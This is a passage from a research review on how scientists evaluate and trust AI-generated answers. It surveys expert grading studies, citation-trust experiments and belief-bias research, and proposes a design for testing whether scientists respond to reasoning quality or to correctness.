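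The 16 scientists judged work in broad fields. Guo and colleagues instead recruited 12 specialists in cuprate superconductors, who knew the literature on that problem about as well as anyone does. The specialists wrote 67 questions, and the researchers collected answers from six systems in December 2024. ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 could search the web. NotebookLM and a custom-built system used a library of 1,726 experimental papers, most of them from the reference lists of 15 review articles that the specialists had recommended.

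Nine of the specialists graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) for each of four qualities:

- **Balance:** whether the answer gives several views where physicists disagree.
- **Comprehensiveness:** whether it includes the known experimental facts.
- **Succinctness:** whether it is brief and clear.
- **Evidence:** whether it rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them properly.

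Two specialists also graded images from the two systems that regularly supplied them.

NotebookLM scored significantly higher than every other system for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. The paper puts NotebookLM marginally ahead on succinctness, but Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, an account of the same study, call it the least succinct of the six systems.

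Guo and colleagues credit the curated library for the better scores. But the custom system used the same papers and still scored significantly lower than NotebookLM on all three qualities, so the library alone can't explain NotebookLM's lead. The custom system wasn't significantly better than any web-based system on comprehensiveness, and on balance it clearly beat only Perplexity and Claude. On evidence, the significance tests suggest that it beat only Claude and did worse than the other three. Guo and colleagues attribute its lower scores to its simple method of finding passages. They had also instructed NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, which must have helped its score for balance. Many of the researchers work at Google, which makes NotebookLM. Blind grading protects against favouritism, though a specialist might have recognised NotebookLM's answers because they were always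 divided into perspectives.

The specialists thought that the systems handled factual questions well. All six gave a satisfactory figure when asked at what chemical composition a certain change occurs in one cuprate. They did worse when the answer depended on how experiments relate to one another:

- **Missed connections.** The systems overlooked important papers on quantum criticality that were in the library but didn't use the phrase. A specialist knows that those experiments bear on the question.
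- **Outdated claims.** They repeated early findings without noticing that later work had revised them.
- **Weak sources.** The web-based systems often cited popular articles or unreviewed papers, and mixed speculation with accepted results.
- **Unread figures.** Neither system that supplied images could interpret them. When asked how large the vortices in these superconductors are, neither found the well-known image whose scale bar shows a width of about 100 ångströms.

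Guo and colleagues warn that, because the systems write in an authoritative tone, even subtle inaccuracies can mislead non-experts.

The systems are now two years old, and some panel members noticed improvements in newer ones while the team was writing the paper, so the specific failures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The criteria are likely to stay useful longer because they reflect what specialists needed from answers that nobody could simply mark right or wrong.

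### Citations unrelated to the answer

The SciArena researchers seemed to care whether citations were relevant. Members of the public care less, judging by an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 303 people through Prolific, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants were given relevant web pages as citations, and others were given pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

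Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust, but four more made no significant difference. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with none.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is thin. The gain of 0.13 is close to the estimate's uncertainty of roughly 0.1, and the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The data show more convincingly that random citations did surprisingly little damage. People trusted an answer with a link to a page about a different subject at least about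 as much as an answer with no link, even though the mismatch should make the answer look careless.

The simplest explanation is that participants rarely checked the citations. They could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over its number, but did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference well within chance). Their trust in the chatbot's later answers didn't fall.

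Scientists would probably notice an irrelevant source more often than the public would, since they know the names and journals in their field. SciArena's citations also show an author and year, which a specialist may recognise without clicking. But a specialist can recognise a plausible author without checking what the paper found, and NASA scientists overlooked invented citation details, which shows that experts don't always look closely. There is still no direct test of how much an irrelevant citation affects a scientist's trust, because the experiment that assigned citations at random used members of the public as judges, and the expert studies didn't randomise citations.

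### What a preference can show about trust

A vote records which of two answers a scientist prefers, but not whether they would rely on either one. A scientist who would believe both answers and one who would believe neither can cast the same vote. SciArena's leaderboard scores have the same limitation, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts votes only from differences in strength. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave the predicted votes unchanged. Researchers could make an absolute judgment by choosing "both bad", but they did so in only 2.8% of votes, and an answer that avoids this label may still not be good enough to cite.

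A preference can also reflect how useful an answer is without showing how much the scientist trusts it. A researcher new to a topic may choose the answer with more papers because it gives her more to read, and then check every claim in it. Her vote would look the same as one from someone who intended to copy the answer into a grant application. The superconductivity specialists distinguished between these uses. They were surprised by how competent some of the answers were and considered the systems a useful starting point for newcomers, but judged them unsuitable for serious scholarly use without an expert's supervision.

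The votes are better evidence about which features scientists notice and reward. Relevant citations, a range of sources and additional content each made an answer more likely to win in at least one of these studies, and each could plausibly make a scientist more willing to believe the answer. But none of the studies asked voters whether they believed the answer they chose or would use it in their work, and none tested whether the winning answers contained fewer false claims. Whether a preference for additional content leads scientists to better or worse answers depends on whether that content is accurate or made up by the AI.

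## How prior belief shapes what scientists accept

Scientists usually have some opinion on a question before they ask an AI about it. They may accept an answer that matches their opinion without looking hard at the reasoning, or reject a sound argument because its conclusion contradicts their opinion. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises.

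### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

In the classic demonstration, *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), 24 students read short passages, each containing two premises, and judged whether a conclusion had to follow if everything in the passage was true. Each student judged four arguments, one for each combination of valid or invalid reasoning and a believable or unbelievable conclusion.

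Two of the arguments used the same premises: nothing addictive is cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap. One concluded that some cigarettes aren't addictive, which follows from the premises but is hard to believe. The other concluded that some addictive things aren't cigarettes, which everyone knows is true but doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

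The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when they believed the conclusion, but accepted valid ones 38 points more often when they didn't. Psychologists call this an interaction between validity and belief.

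Two more experiments, with 64 and 32 students, gave less extreme results. Overall, the 120 students accepted 71% of invalid arguments and 88% of valid ones when the conclusion was believable, compared with 10% and 57% when it was unbelievable. They were therefore much better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable (d′ of about 1.45) than when it was believable (about 0.6).

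In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for belief bias. One is selective scrutiny, in which people check the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. The other is that people misunderstand logical necessity. For example, the premises about cigarettes are consistent with the believable conclusion but don't prove it, and a student may think that is enough.

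Evans and colleagues had some students think aloud, and the recordings don't fit selective scrutiny very well. Students discussed the conclusion without mentioning a premise in 43% of the problems with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones. That difference is too small to explain the interaction. Students who worked from the premises to the conclusion still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion.

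The students had no experience of such puzzles, and the instruction to treat the premises as true made their knowledge of cigarettes irrelevant. A scientist reading an AI's answer has no such instruction. If she is sure that a conclusion is false and the argument for it is valid, she has good reason to look for a false premise.

### Scientists judging evidence they disagree with

Scientists also rate evidence more highly when it agrees with what they already believe. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, called this an agreement effect and found it in two studies, the first with advanced graduate students in the sciences. According to MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, Koehler gave the students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them research of high or low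 quality. They rated research more highly when it supported their new beliefs, particularly if those beliefs were strong.

The second study, described in the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), used working scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception (ESP). Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Each respondent read a report of an invented telepathy experiment with either a positive or a negative result. The methods were good in some versions and bad in others, depending on how the experimenters randomised the trials, how they separated the sender from the receiver, and whether the judges were blind.

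Both groups rated the experiment more favourably when its result supported their own view. The effect was larger among the sceptics, though only marginally significant (p < 0.10). This is weak evidence that sceptics are more biased than believers, because there were only about 39 sceptics, split across four versions of the report. The scientists' written comments showed less bias than their ratings. Most comments were negative, and the better-designed experiment didn't receive significantly fewer negative comments.

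*Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* (Kaplan, 2009) summarises Koehler's explanation that scientists assume a study was done properly when they agree with its findings, and become sceptical when they don't. Kaplan saw something similar when she interviewed ten students who had taken a statistics course. They looked for flaws in the design of an ESP experiment, but none mentioned design when discussing two medical studies whose results they believed.

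An older experiment suggests that agreement can also make scientists miss errors. MacCoun describes a 1977 study in which Mahoney sent experts in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript that differed only in their results and discussion. The experts rated the identical methods more highly when the results supported their own approach. The manuscript also contained an unintended but technically relevant typing error, which reviewers were significantly more likely to spot when they disliked the results.

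It is unclear whether experience reduces the influence of prior belief. Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, showed 623 biology researchers ambiguous scatterplots and changed only the labels. The researchers' expectations affected how they read the plots, but less so among the most experienced. In contrast, Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, report that beliefs influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. Yet only the scientists (graduate students and faculty) noticed when experimental results were weak. Experts may therefore be good at finding flaws but still look for them selectively.

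### Which AI ideas scientists would pursue

The largest body of evidence on working scientists and AI concerns research ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI model extracted each paper's puzzle, some background, and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 AI models, which proposed their own hypotheses.

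In one example, an AI model had to suggest why small loans to groups have higher repayment rates than loans to similar individuals. The model was not shown the human hypothesis, which is that group members watch and put pressure on one another.

Each scientist received five AI hypotheses based on their own paper. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether they could design a test of it) and probability of being true. After reading all five, they rated how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper, which Bao and colleagues call adoption. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. This is the same survey whose ratings AI judges matched poorly. The respondents resembled the other scientists invited in age, publications, citations and past use of AI, but nobody could check whether they differed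 in their opinion of AI.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so a simple comparison across scientists could mislead. A generous rater would score ideas high for both probability and adoption even if one had nothing to do with the other. Bao and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each rating with the same scientist's average. If a biologist rates five ideas 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for probability, the model treats them as −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. The main part of the equation is

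adoption = 0.31 × probability + 0.13 × feasibility + 0.12 × novelty + 1.28 × resemblance + …

where each term on the right is the difference from that scientist's own average. The remaining terms include the averages themselves, field, seniority and past AI use. An idea that a scientist considered two points more probable than usual scored about 0.6 points higher for adoption. Two extra points of feasibility or novelty were each worth only about a quarter of a point.

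Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse and prefer ideas that are likely to succeed. However, each scientist gave all their ratings in one sitting, so liking an idea may have led them to rate it as more likely to succeed.

Scientists rated hypotheses rather than answers, and nobody knew which were true, so the probability ratings measure perceived correctness. Scientists were instructed to judge how believable a hypothesis sounded and told that a probable one "should be intuitive", which is close to asking whether it fits what they already think. The study shows that scientists prefer ideas they believe. Because the hypotheses were typically one to three sentences long, with little or no supporting argument, it can't show whether a good argument would have changed their minds.

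#### Ideas like their own

Scientists preferred AI ideas that resembled the hypotheses in their own papers. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a language model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. A score near 1 means the two texts have almost the same meaning.

Resemblance mostly varies between 0 and 1, while probability runs from 1 to 9, so their coefficients in the equation are not directly comparable. An increase of 0.1 in resemblance corresponds to 0.13 more points of adoption, less than half as much as one extra point of probability. One of the paper's captions nevertheless describes resemblance as the strongest single driver of adoption, presumably because its coefficient, 1.28, is the largest number in the equation.

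Resemblance also affects adoption indirectly, through the other ratings. For each extra 0.1 of resemblance, scientists rated an idea 0.34 points more probable, 0.23 points more feasible and 0.32 points less novel. Multiplying these differences by their weights in the equation adds about 0.10 points of adoption to the direct 0.13. So roughly two-fifths of scientists' preference for ideas like their own comes from rating them as better, mainly because they seem more likely to be true.

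This may be reasonable, because the authors had usually tested their own hypotheses and may have found evidence for them. So an AI idea that resembled one of them could well be true. It is harder to see why they would want to study it again. Perhaps a similar idea looked like a natural next step, or people like to see their own thinking confirmed.

#### Fields and seniority

Scientists with more citations were less willing to adopt AI ideas. The difference between the least- and most-cited scientists in a field was 0.16 points on average, but it varied widely between fields. The table also shows how much an extra point of probability mattered in each field.

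| Field | Rise in adoption per extra point of probability | Fall in adoption from least- to most-cited scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Chemistry | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Biology | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Medicine | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Overall, social scientists were the least willing to adopt AI ideas and researchers in medicine the most. Senior social scientists account for this difference; among the least-cited researchers, the fields didn't differ significantly. Bao and colleagues describe senior scientists in every field as more sceptical, but the effect is small outside social science.

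Seniority had no clear effect on how novel, feasible or probable scientists considered the ideas. A senior sociologist apparently found an AI's idea about as believable as a junior one did, but was less interested in working on it, perhaps because she had plenty of ideas of her own. Scientists who find the same kind of idea similarly believable can therefore differ in whether they accept it.

The paper also argues that senior social scientists' scepticism is "earned", because AI ideas in social science received lower ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. But social scientists gave those ratings themselves. Without knowing which ideas were true, nobody can tell whether the ideas were worse or the raters were harsher.

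To explain the greater weight on probability in biology and medicine, Bao and colleagues point to the cost of failed experiments, which makes improbable ideas expensive to pursue.

### Agreeing with the reasons but not the decision

These studies suggest that people like conclusions that match their own, but another experiment found that people sometimes care more about whether the reasons match. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 online participants in the US and UK eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. These dilemmas call for personal and moral advice, which has no reference answer.

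The participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. Three AI advisers then responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the decision that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision but gave reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision, for example by arguing that the extra money from a promotion would help someone care for their family.

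Participants chose to ask the third adviser most often, 40% of the time. They chose it about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons, and 10 points more often than the one that matched only their decision. When participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, this preference weakened and shifted towards the adviser that matched on both. Participants were also warier when the AI had more control. They rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult one, and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

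This doesn't contradict belief bias, because people can consult someone without accepting what they say. A person may want an adviser who cares about the same things but offers a different view. Park and colleagues also inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire, so participants may sometimes have preferred the other decision. The reasons differed in the values behind them, not in how well they supported the decision. A chemist might similarly want to consult a colleague who shares her standards of evidence but disagrees with her, although nobody has tested this with scientific answers.

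### When prior belief is a good guide

Bayes' rule requires scientists to take their prior beliefs into account, so doing so isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose an AI's argument is ten times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. A scientist who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true should become 91% sure of it. If she had given it a 1% chance, she should become only about 9% sure, and she would need evidence 99 times as strong to reach 91%. Two scientists can therefore agree about the quality of an argument, disagree about its conclusion, and both be reasoning correctly.

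People who ignore prior plausibility make mistakes too. In *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, students and other members of the public rated an implausible treatment about as highly as a plausible one after reading favourable results. Their average rating of the implausible treatment was moderately lower, at 48.5%, when the article explained why the results were questionable. The plausible treatment's average rating was 69.2%.

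A conclusion can be legitimate evidence about reasoning that the reader can't check. Suppose a physicist is 90% sure of a result, and half of an AI's calculations are sound. Sound calculations give the right result 90% of the time and faulty ones 50% of the time. The chance that a calculation is sound then rises from 50% to 62% if the AI agrees with her and falls to 26% if it disagrees. Some of Koehler's agreement effect may be rational for the same reason, since a report never reveals everything about how an experiment was done.

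MacCoun adds a second defence, which concerns how sure someone should be before accepting a claim. The threshold that minimises regret is

threshold = cost of accepting a false claim ÷ (cost of accepting a false claim + cost of rejecting a true one)

If publishing a false result is four times as bad as missing a true one, a scientist should accept a claim only when she is more than 80% sure of it (4 ÷ (4 + 1)). A colleague who only wants a promising idea for a pilot experiment could reasonably accept the same claim when he is 30% sure.

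Neither defence allows scientists to judge the same visible evidence differently depending on whether they already believe the claim. A dropped minus sign in a derivation is an error whether or not the physicist likes the result. She can reasonably believe the result on other grounds, but she can't count the derivation as support for it. MacCoun describes a well-known 1979 study by Lord and colleagues, who argued that their participants' main mistake came after they had interpreted the evidence in light of a belief. The participants then used that evidence to strengthen the same belief, which in effect counts the belief twice.

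An AI's agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems if the AI was trained on the same literature the scientist learned from. It isn't an independent second opinion, because the AI may repeat the consensus whether or not the consensus is true. Something similar may have misled the trivia players, who kept their wrong first answers far more often when an AI repeated them.

### Telling good judgement from bias

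Researchers can test whether prior belief is replacing scrutiny by having some scientists judge the reasoning without knowing the conclusion. For example, one group of physicists could mark each step of an AI's derivation with the final result hidden, while a second group marks the same steps knowing the result. If the second group is using prior belief properly, its marks should match the first group's, even if it rejects the conclusion. If its marks are higher when the result is welcome and lower when it is unwelcome, the physicists are judging the steps by whether they agree with the result.

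Both groups have to mark every step. Otherwise, a physicist may find more errors in a derivation with an unwelcome conclusion because she looked harder, which is sensible if she thinks an error is more likely. The steps also have to be visible and checkable, because a reader who can't check a step has good reason to judge it partly by the conclusion.

*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged the quality of politically relevant research before learning its results, and others judged it afterwards. Knowing the results biased the evaluations, and people's political preferences had an effect separate from their prior beliefs. The effect of preferences is hard to defend as rational, because wanting something to be true isn't evidence for it.

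These participants were political partisans, not scientists. A chemist is probably less emotionally invested in a reaction mechanism than a partisan is in gun control, unless she has spent years defending that mechanism.

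## How to design a study that separates reasoning from correctness

Sound reasoning and correct conclusions usually occur together, so researchers who show scientists ordinary AI answers can't tell which of the two the scientists are responding to. The researchers have to choose or write answers that reach a wrong conclusion through sound reasoning or a correct one through flawed reasoning.

### A worked example

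Suppose 24 scientists each judge 20 AI answers in their own field, five from each combination of right or wrong conclusion and sound or faulty reasoning. They decide whether to accept each conclusion as right, which gives 480 judgements, or 120 for each combination. These are invented acceptance rates:

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 90% | 55% |
| Wrong conclusion | 50% | 15% |

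Three quantities summarise the table:

effect of reasoning = [(90 − 55) + (50 − 15)] ÷ 2 = 35 points

effect of correctness = [(90 − 50) + (55 − 15)] ÷ 2 = 40 points

interaction = (90 − 55) − (50 − 15) = 0 points

An interaction of zero means that faulty reasoning reduces support for an answer by the same amount whether the conclusion is right or wrong. Belief bias could produce a nonzero interaction, because scientists might look for faults mainly when they doubt the conclusion. Such an interaction would be hard to detect in a study of this size. Even if all 480 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way for each main effect and 15 for the interaction.

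The truth of a conclusion can sway a reader only through something she already knows, works out or looks up. The 40-point effect therefore measures how much scientists can tell about a conclusion without relying on the argument. It should almost vanish in a field they know nothing about.

We can't tell from the 35 points whether sound reasoning increases scientists' acceptance or faulty reasoning reduces it. To find out, researchers need to include some conclusions with no reasoning. If scientists accepted 90% of the correct conclusions shown without reasoning, the sound arguments would not have raised acceptance.

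A study that used ordinary answers would overstate how well scientists recognise right conclusions. In the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 130 of the 154 right conclusions had error-free reasoning and none of the 83 wrong ones did. At the invented rates, scientists would accept about 85% of those right conclusions and 15% of the wrong ones. About 30 points of that 70-point gap would come from the reasoning.

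### Wrong conclusions from good arguments

A study can't fully cross reasoning quality with correctness, because valid steps from true premises can't lead to a wrong conclusion. Every answer in the "wrong but sound" group therefore has a fault, and researchers can only choose whether to put it in a premise, a calculation or a fact that the answer leaves out.

Suppose the question is how long a sample of iodine-131 takes to fall to an eighth of its original radioactivity. The half-life is about 8 days and an eighth is three halvings, so the answer is 24 days. Changing the half-life and the number of halvings produces all four combinations:

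| | Three halvings (correct) | Four halvings (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 8 days (true) | 24 days: right, sound | 32 days: wrong, faulty |
| Half-life of 6 days (false) | 18 days: wrong, sound apart from the premise | 24 days: right, faulty |

A reader who doesn't remember the half-life will find nothing wrong with the argument for 18 days. The faulty argument for 24 days reaches the correct answer only because two errors cancel, so a reader has two chances to spot a problem instead of one. Researchers could avoid this imbalance by keeping the true half-life and the three halvings but giving a bad reason for the number three, such as that iodine-131 decays in three stages.

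The type of fault in an answer determines what the study tests. A false premise tests whether scientists remember a fact or look it up. A calculation error tests whether they redo the calculation, and is a poor choice for the "sound" group because anyone who checks the steps will find it. A missing fact is the hardest fault to notice, since every statement in the answer can be true. For example, an answer about superconductors might describe early experiments accurately but omit the later papers that revised their conclusions. Omissions are probably also the most common way for a good scientific argument to fail, so they are worth including even though it takes a specialist to write them. Researchers should report results for each type of fault separately.

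### Natural errors and planted ones

Researchers can collect a model's errors or plant their own. Natural errors are more realistic, and some are hard to imagine in advance. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* describes questions that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly got wrong. In one, all four attempts correctly found three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers, giving about 0.09 instead of 192. In another, all four attempts applied a valid rule about the centre of mass to the places where fragments of an exploding projectile land. The fragments can land at different times, so the rule doesn't apply without a further assumption.

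Strong models make too few errors to give a study enough wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 50 problems that Chandra and colleagues collected, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, both with web access, missed 23 and 29. But some of the weaker models' errors, such as using a five-dimensional formula in a four-dimensional problem, would have been obvious to an expert. Scientists who caught these might still miss a strong model's errors.

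Natural errors also tend to occur on hard questions, so scientists who accept wrong answers may be responding to the difficulty of the question rather than to anything in the answer. And leading models very rarely reach a right conclusion without a working argument.

Researchers can solve both problems by planting errors. They can write all four versions of an answer to the same question and show each scientist only one, so that every version gets the same number of readers and the question is equally difficult for all of them. The versions should match in length, layout, citations and stated confidence. Editing has to be thorough, because a changed premise affects every later line, and a leftover number from the original would reveal the error.

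Planted errors may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones. To check, researchers can time specialists from outside the study as they mark the first false step in each answer. If the specialists find planted errors in 2 minutes and natural ones in 20, the study will overestimate how well scientists catch natural errors.

A study can also use both natural and planted errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested AI judges on 96 wrong answers that a model had produced naturally and, separately, on 70 wrong answers it had deliberately written to easy questions. A study of scientists could use planted errors for the main comparison and include a few natural ones to check that participants treat both kinds similarly.

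### Choosing questions and running the sessions

Because one set of 20 questions won't suit 24 scientists from different specialties, researchers could recruit six from each of four specialties and write 20 questions for each group. Some questions will still fall outside a participant's knowledge, so researchers should ask about familiarity before each answer, as Palod and colleagues did.

In that study, only people who said they knew the solution gave their own answer first. With scientists, it would be better to ask everyone to make a quick prediction and say how sure they are, since a full solution could take a day. To test whether recording a prediction makes scientists defend it, researchers could instead ask only a random half for predictions and compare the two halves.

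Neither the scientists taking part nor the person running the session should know which model wrote an answer, which combination of reasoning quality and correctness it represents, or how many answers are wrong. Researchers can tell the scientists that some answers contain errors. At the end, the scientists need a list of the false claims, because they will have just spent hours reading them in their own field.

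Researchers should show each scientist the answers in a random order, with every combination of reasoning quality and correctness appearing equally often early and late. Otherwise, they might mistake the scientists' growing tiredness or suspicion for an effect of the answers. The NASA checklist study had this kind of problem, because the experts always used the checklist second. Researchers should also hold feedback until the end, because a scientist who learns that she accepted a wrong answer will read the next one differently.

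Access to sources probably increases the effect of correctness, because scientists who can open papers can check a conclusion against them. Without sources, they have to depend more on the argument. Unrestricted access is closer to ordinary work, but it also lets participants paste the question into another AI. Palod and colleagues couldn't rule out this kind of outside help. Researchers can supervise the sessions, or allow searching and record what participants open.

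Time matters for the same reason. Palod and colleagues expected eight problems to take about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes each, which is very little for a research question. At ten minutes each, 20 answers take over three hours, so the study would need two sessions. Researchers could also give scientists only three minutes each for some randomly chosen answers, to test whether they judge an argument by how it looks when they are rushed.

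The payment scheme affects how readily people accept an answer. Palod and colleagues paid the same bonus for every correct judgement, so participants earned most by accepting any answer that was more likely right than wrong. In science, accepting a false result often does more harm than missing a true one, so researchers could add $1 for each right answer a scientist accepts, deduct $4 for each wrong one and pay nothing for a rejection. By MacCoun's threshold formula, accepting an answer would then raise her expected earnings only if she was more than 80% sure it was right.

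### How often the AI should be wrong

Half of the conclusions in the worked example are wrong, which makes the estimates much more precise than they would be with a realistic error rate. The table shows how precisely the 480 judgements would measure over-reliance, assuming that the true rate is 32.5% (the average of 50% and 15%) and that the judgements are independent.

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers each scientist sees | Judgements of wrong answers | Margin of error for over-reliance |
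|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 240 | ±6 points |
| 80% | 4 | 96 | ±9 points |
| 95% | 1 | 24 | ±19 points |

To compare right and wrong answers with the same precision, researchers would need about five times as many judgements when 95% of the answers are right as when 50% are, or roughly 126 scientists instead of 24. This is because precision depends roughly on the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 at 95%.

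This design is less realistic because the AI is wrong half the time, far more often than Astra is on well-posed calculations. Scientists who notice several errors will probably start reading more carefully and rejecting more answers. The study would then underestimate how often they accept wrong answers in ordinary work, where they may have seen dozens of good answers in a row. It might also exaggerate the effect of reasoning quality, because people who trust a system may not read its arguments closely enough to notice a fault.

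One compromise is to mix in extra answers with right conclusions and sound reasoning. Adding 20 of them to the original 20 raises the AI's accuracy from 50% to 75%, but doubles the reading. Researchers could give the extra answers to only half of the scientists. If those scientists accepted more of the same wrong answers than the others did, the difference would show how much the artificial error rate affects acceptance.

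### Settling the reference answer

An incorrect reference answer makes good judgement look like a mistake. If the AI is right and the reference is wrong, the study will classify a scientist who accepts the AI's conclusion as over-reliant.

Reference solutions can contain errors even when leading experts write them. Chandra and colleagues obtained their problems and solutions from specialists, and at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong than in the final grading. When they examined these cases with the specialists, they found that Astra was right in every case and that the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors. An automated check also found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the team accepted the alternative conventions the models had used.

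*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six tests and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to faulty grading and 19 to the model. One question about the energy of a magnetic system had two defensible answers that differed by a factor of four, because it didn't say which of two standard definitions of spin to use. In another case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

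A few such mistakes can noticeably distort a study of trust. In the worked example, scientists accept on average 72.5% of right conclusions and 32.5% of wrong ones. If two of the ten "wrong" conclusions are actually right, the apparent acceptance of wrong conclusions rises to 0.8 × 32.5 + 0.2 × 72.5 = 40.5%. The estimated effect of correctness then falls from 40 points to 32, even though the scientists' judgments are the same.

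To avoid this, two specialists can solve each question independently before they see the AI's answer, then discuss any differences. They should check the answers that match as well as those that don't. Disagreement with Astra exposed the errors in the physicists' solutions, so any error that an expert shared with the AI would probably have gone unnoticed.

Good questions for such a study have settled answers that participants can't look up. Most of Chandra and colleagues' contributors changed details of a problem they had recently solved, and others took unpublished results from their notes. A trust study could use the same methods. For questions about the literature, a panel can agree on a reference answer and exclude conclusions still in dispute.

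Participants may also find mistakes in the reference answers. Researchers should decide in advance how to handle these objections and have a specialist rule on each one without knowing how many participants accepted the answer. Otherwise, they might end up defining the right answer as whatever most participants believed.

### The statistical model

The 480 judgements aren't independent, because each scientist makes 20 of them and several scientists judge each answer. A mixed-effects logistic regression takes both kinds of overlap into account:

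log odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁R + β₂C + β₃RC + uᵢ + vᵢR + wᵢC + qⱼ

Here R is +½ for sound reasoning and −½ for faulty reasoning, and C is +½ for a right conclusion and −½ for a wrong one. The β terms are fixed effects, which apply to everyone:

- **β₀** is the overall readiness to accept answers.
- **β₁** is the average effect of sound reasoning.
- **β₂** is the average effect of a right conclusion.
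- **β₃** is the interaction, the extent to which the effect of reasoning depends on correctness.

The other terms are random effects. They describe how individual scientists and questions differ from the average, and the model assumes that these differences follow a bell curve:

- **uᵢ** is how readily scientist *i* accepts answers in general.
- **vᵢ** is how much more or less than average sound reasoning affects her.
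- **wᵢ** is the same for correctness, and should be higher for someone who knows the subject well.
- **qⱼ** is how readily scientists accept any answer to question *j*.

The model uses log odds because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. Ignoring the random effects, the invented rates of 90%, 55%, 50% and 15% correspond to log odds of 2.20, 0.20, 0 and −1.73. Sound reasoning adds 2.00 to the log odds when the conclusion is right and 1.73 when it is wrong. These values give β₁ = 1.87, β₂ = 2.07 and β₃ = 0.26.

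The interaction was zero in percentage points but not in log odds. A rise from 55% to 90% multiplies the odds of acceptance by 7.4, while a rise from 15% to 50% multiplies them by 5.7. Either scale is valid, but researchers should choose one before they see the data and report all four percentages with the results.

A small study can't estimate every possible random effect. Hou and colleagues started their analysis of 12,249 SciArena votes with a model that included many random effects, then removed those that didn't improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. For a dataset of 169 comparisons, they included only one, for the scientific field. With 480 judgements, the individual differences vᵢ and wᵢ might be hard to estimate.

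The term for questions should stay, however. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) write in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that researchers often average over the items or ignore them, which can make chance differences look like real effects. If one of five faulty arguments is obviously bad, 24 scientists will all reject it. An analysis that ignores differences between the arguments would treat this as 24 pieces of evidence about faulty reasoning in general.

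### Why few questions limit a study as much as few experts

Judd and colleagues' formulas show how precision depends on both samples. For a rating, such as trust on a numerical scale, they imply that the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

standard error = 2√(S/p + A/q + gE/(pq))

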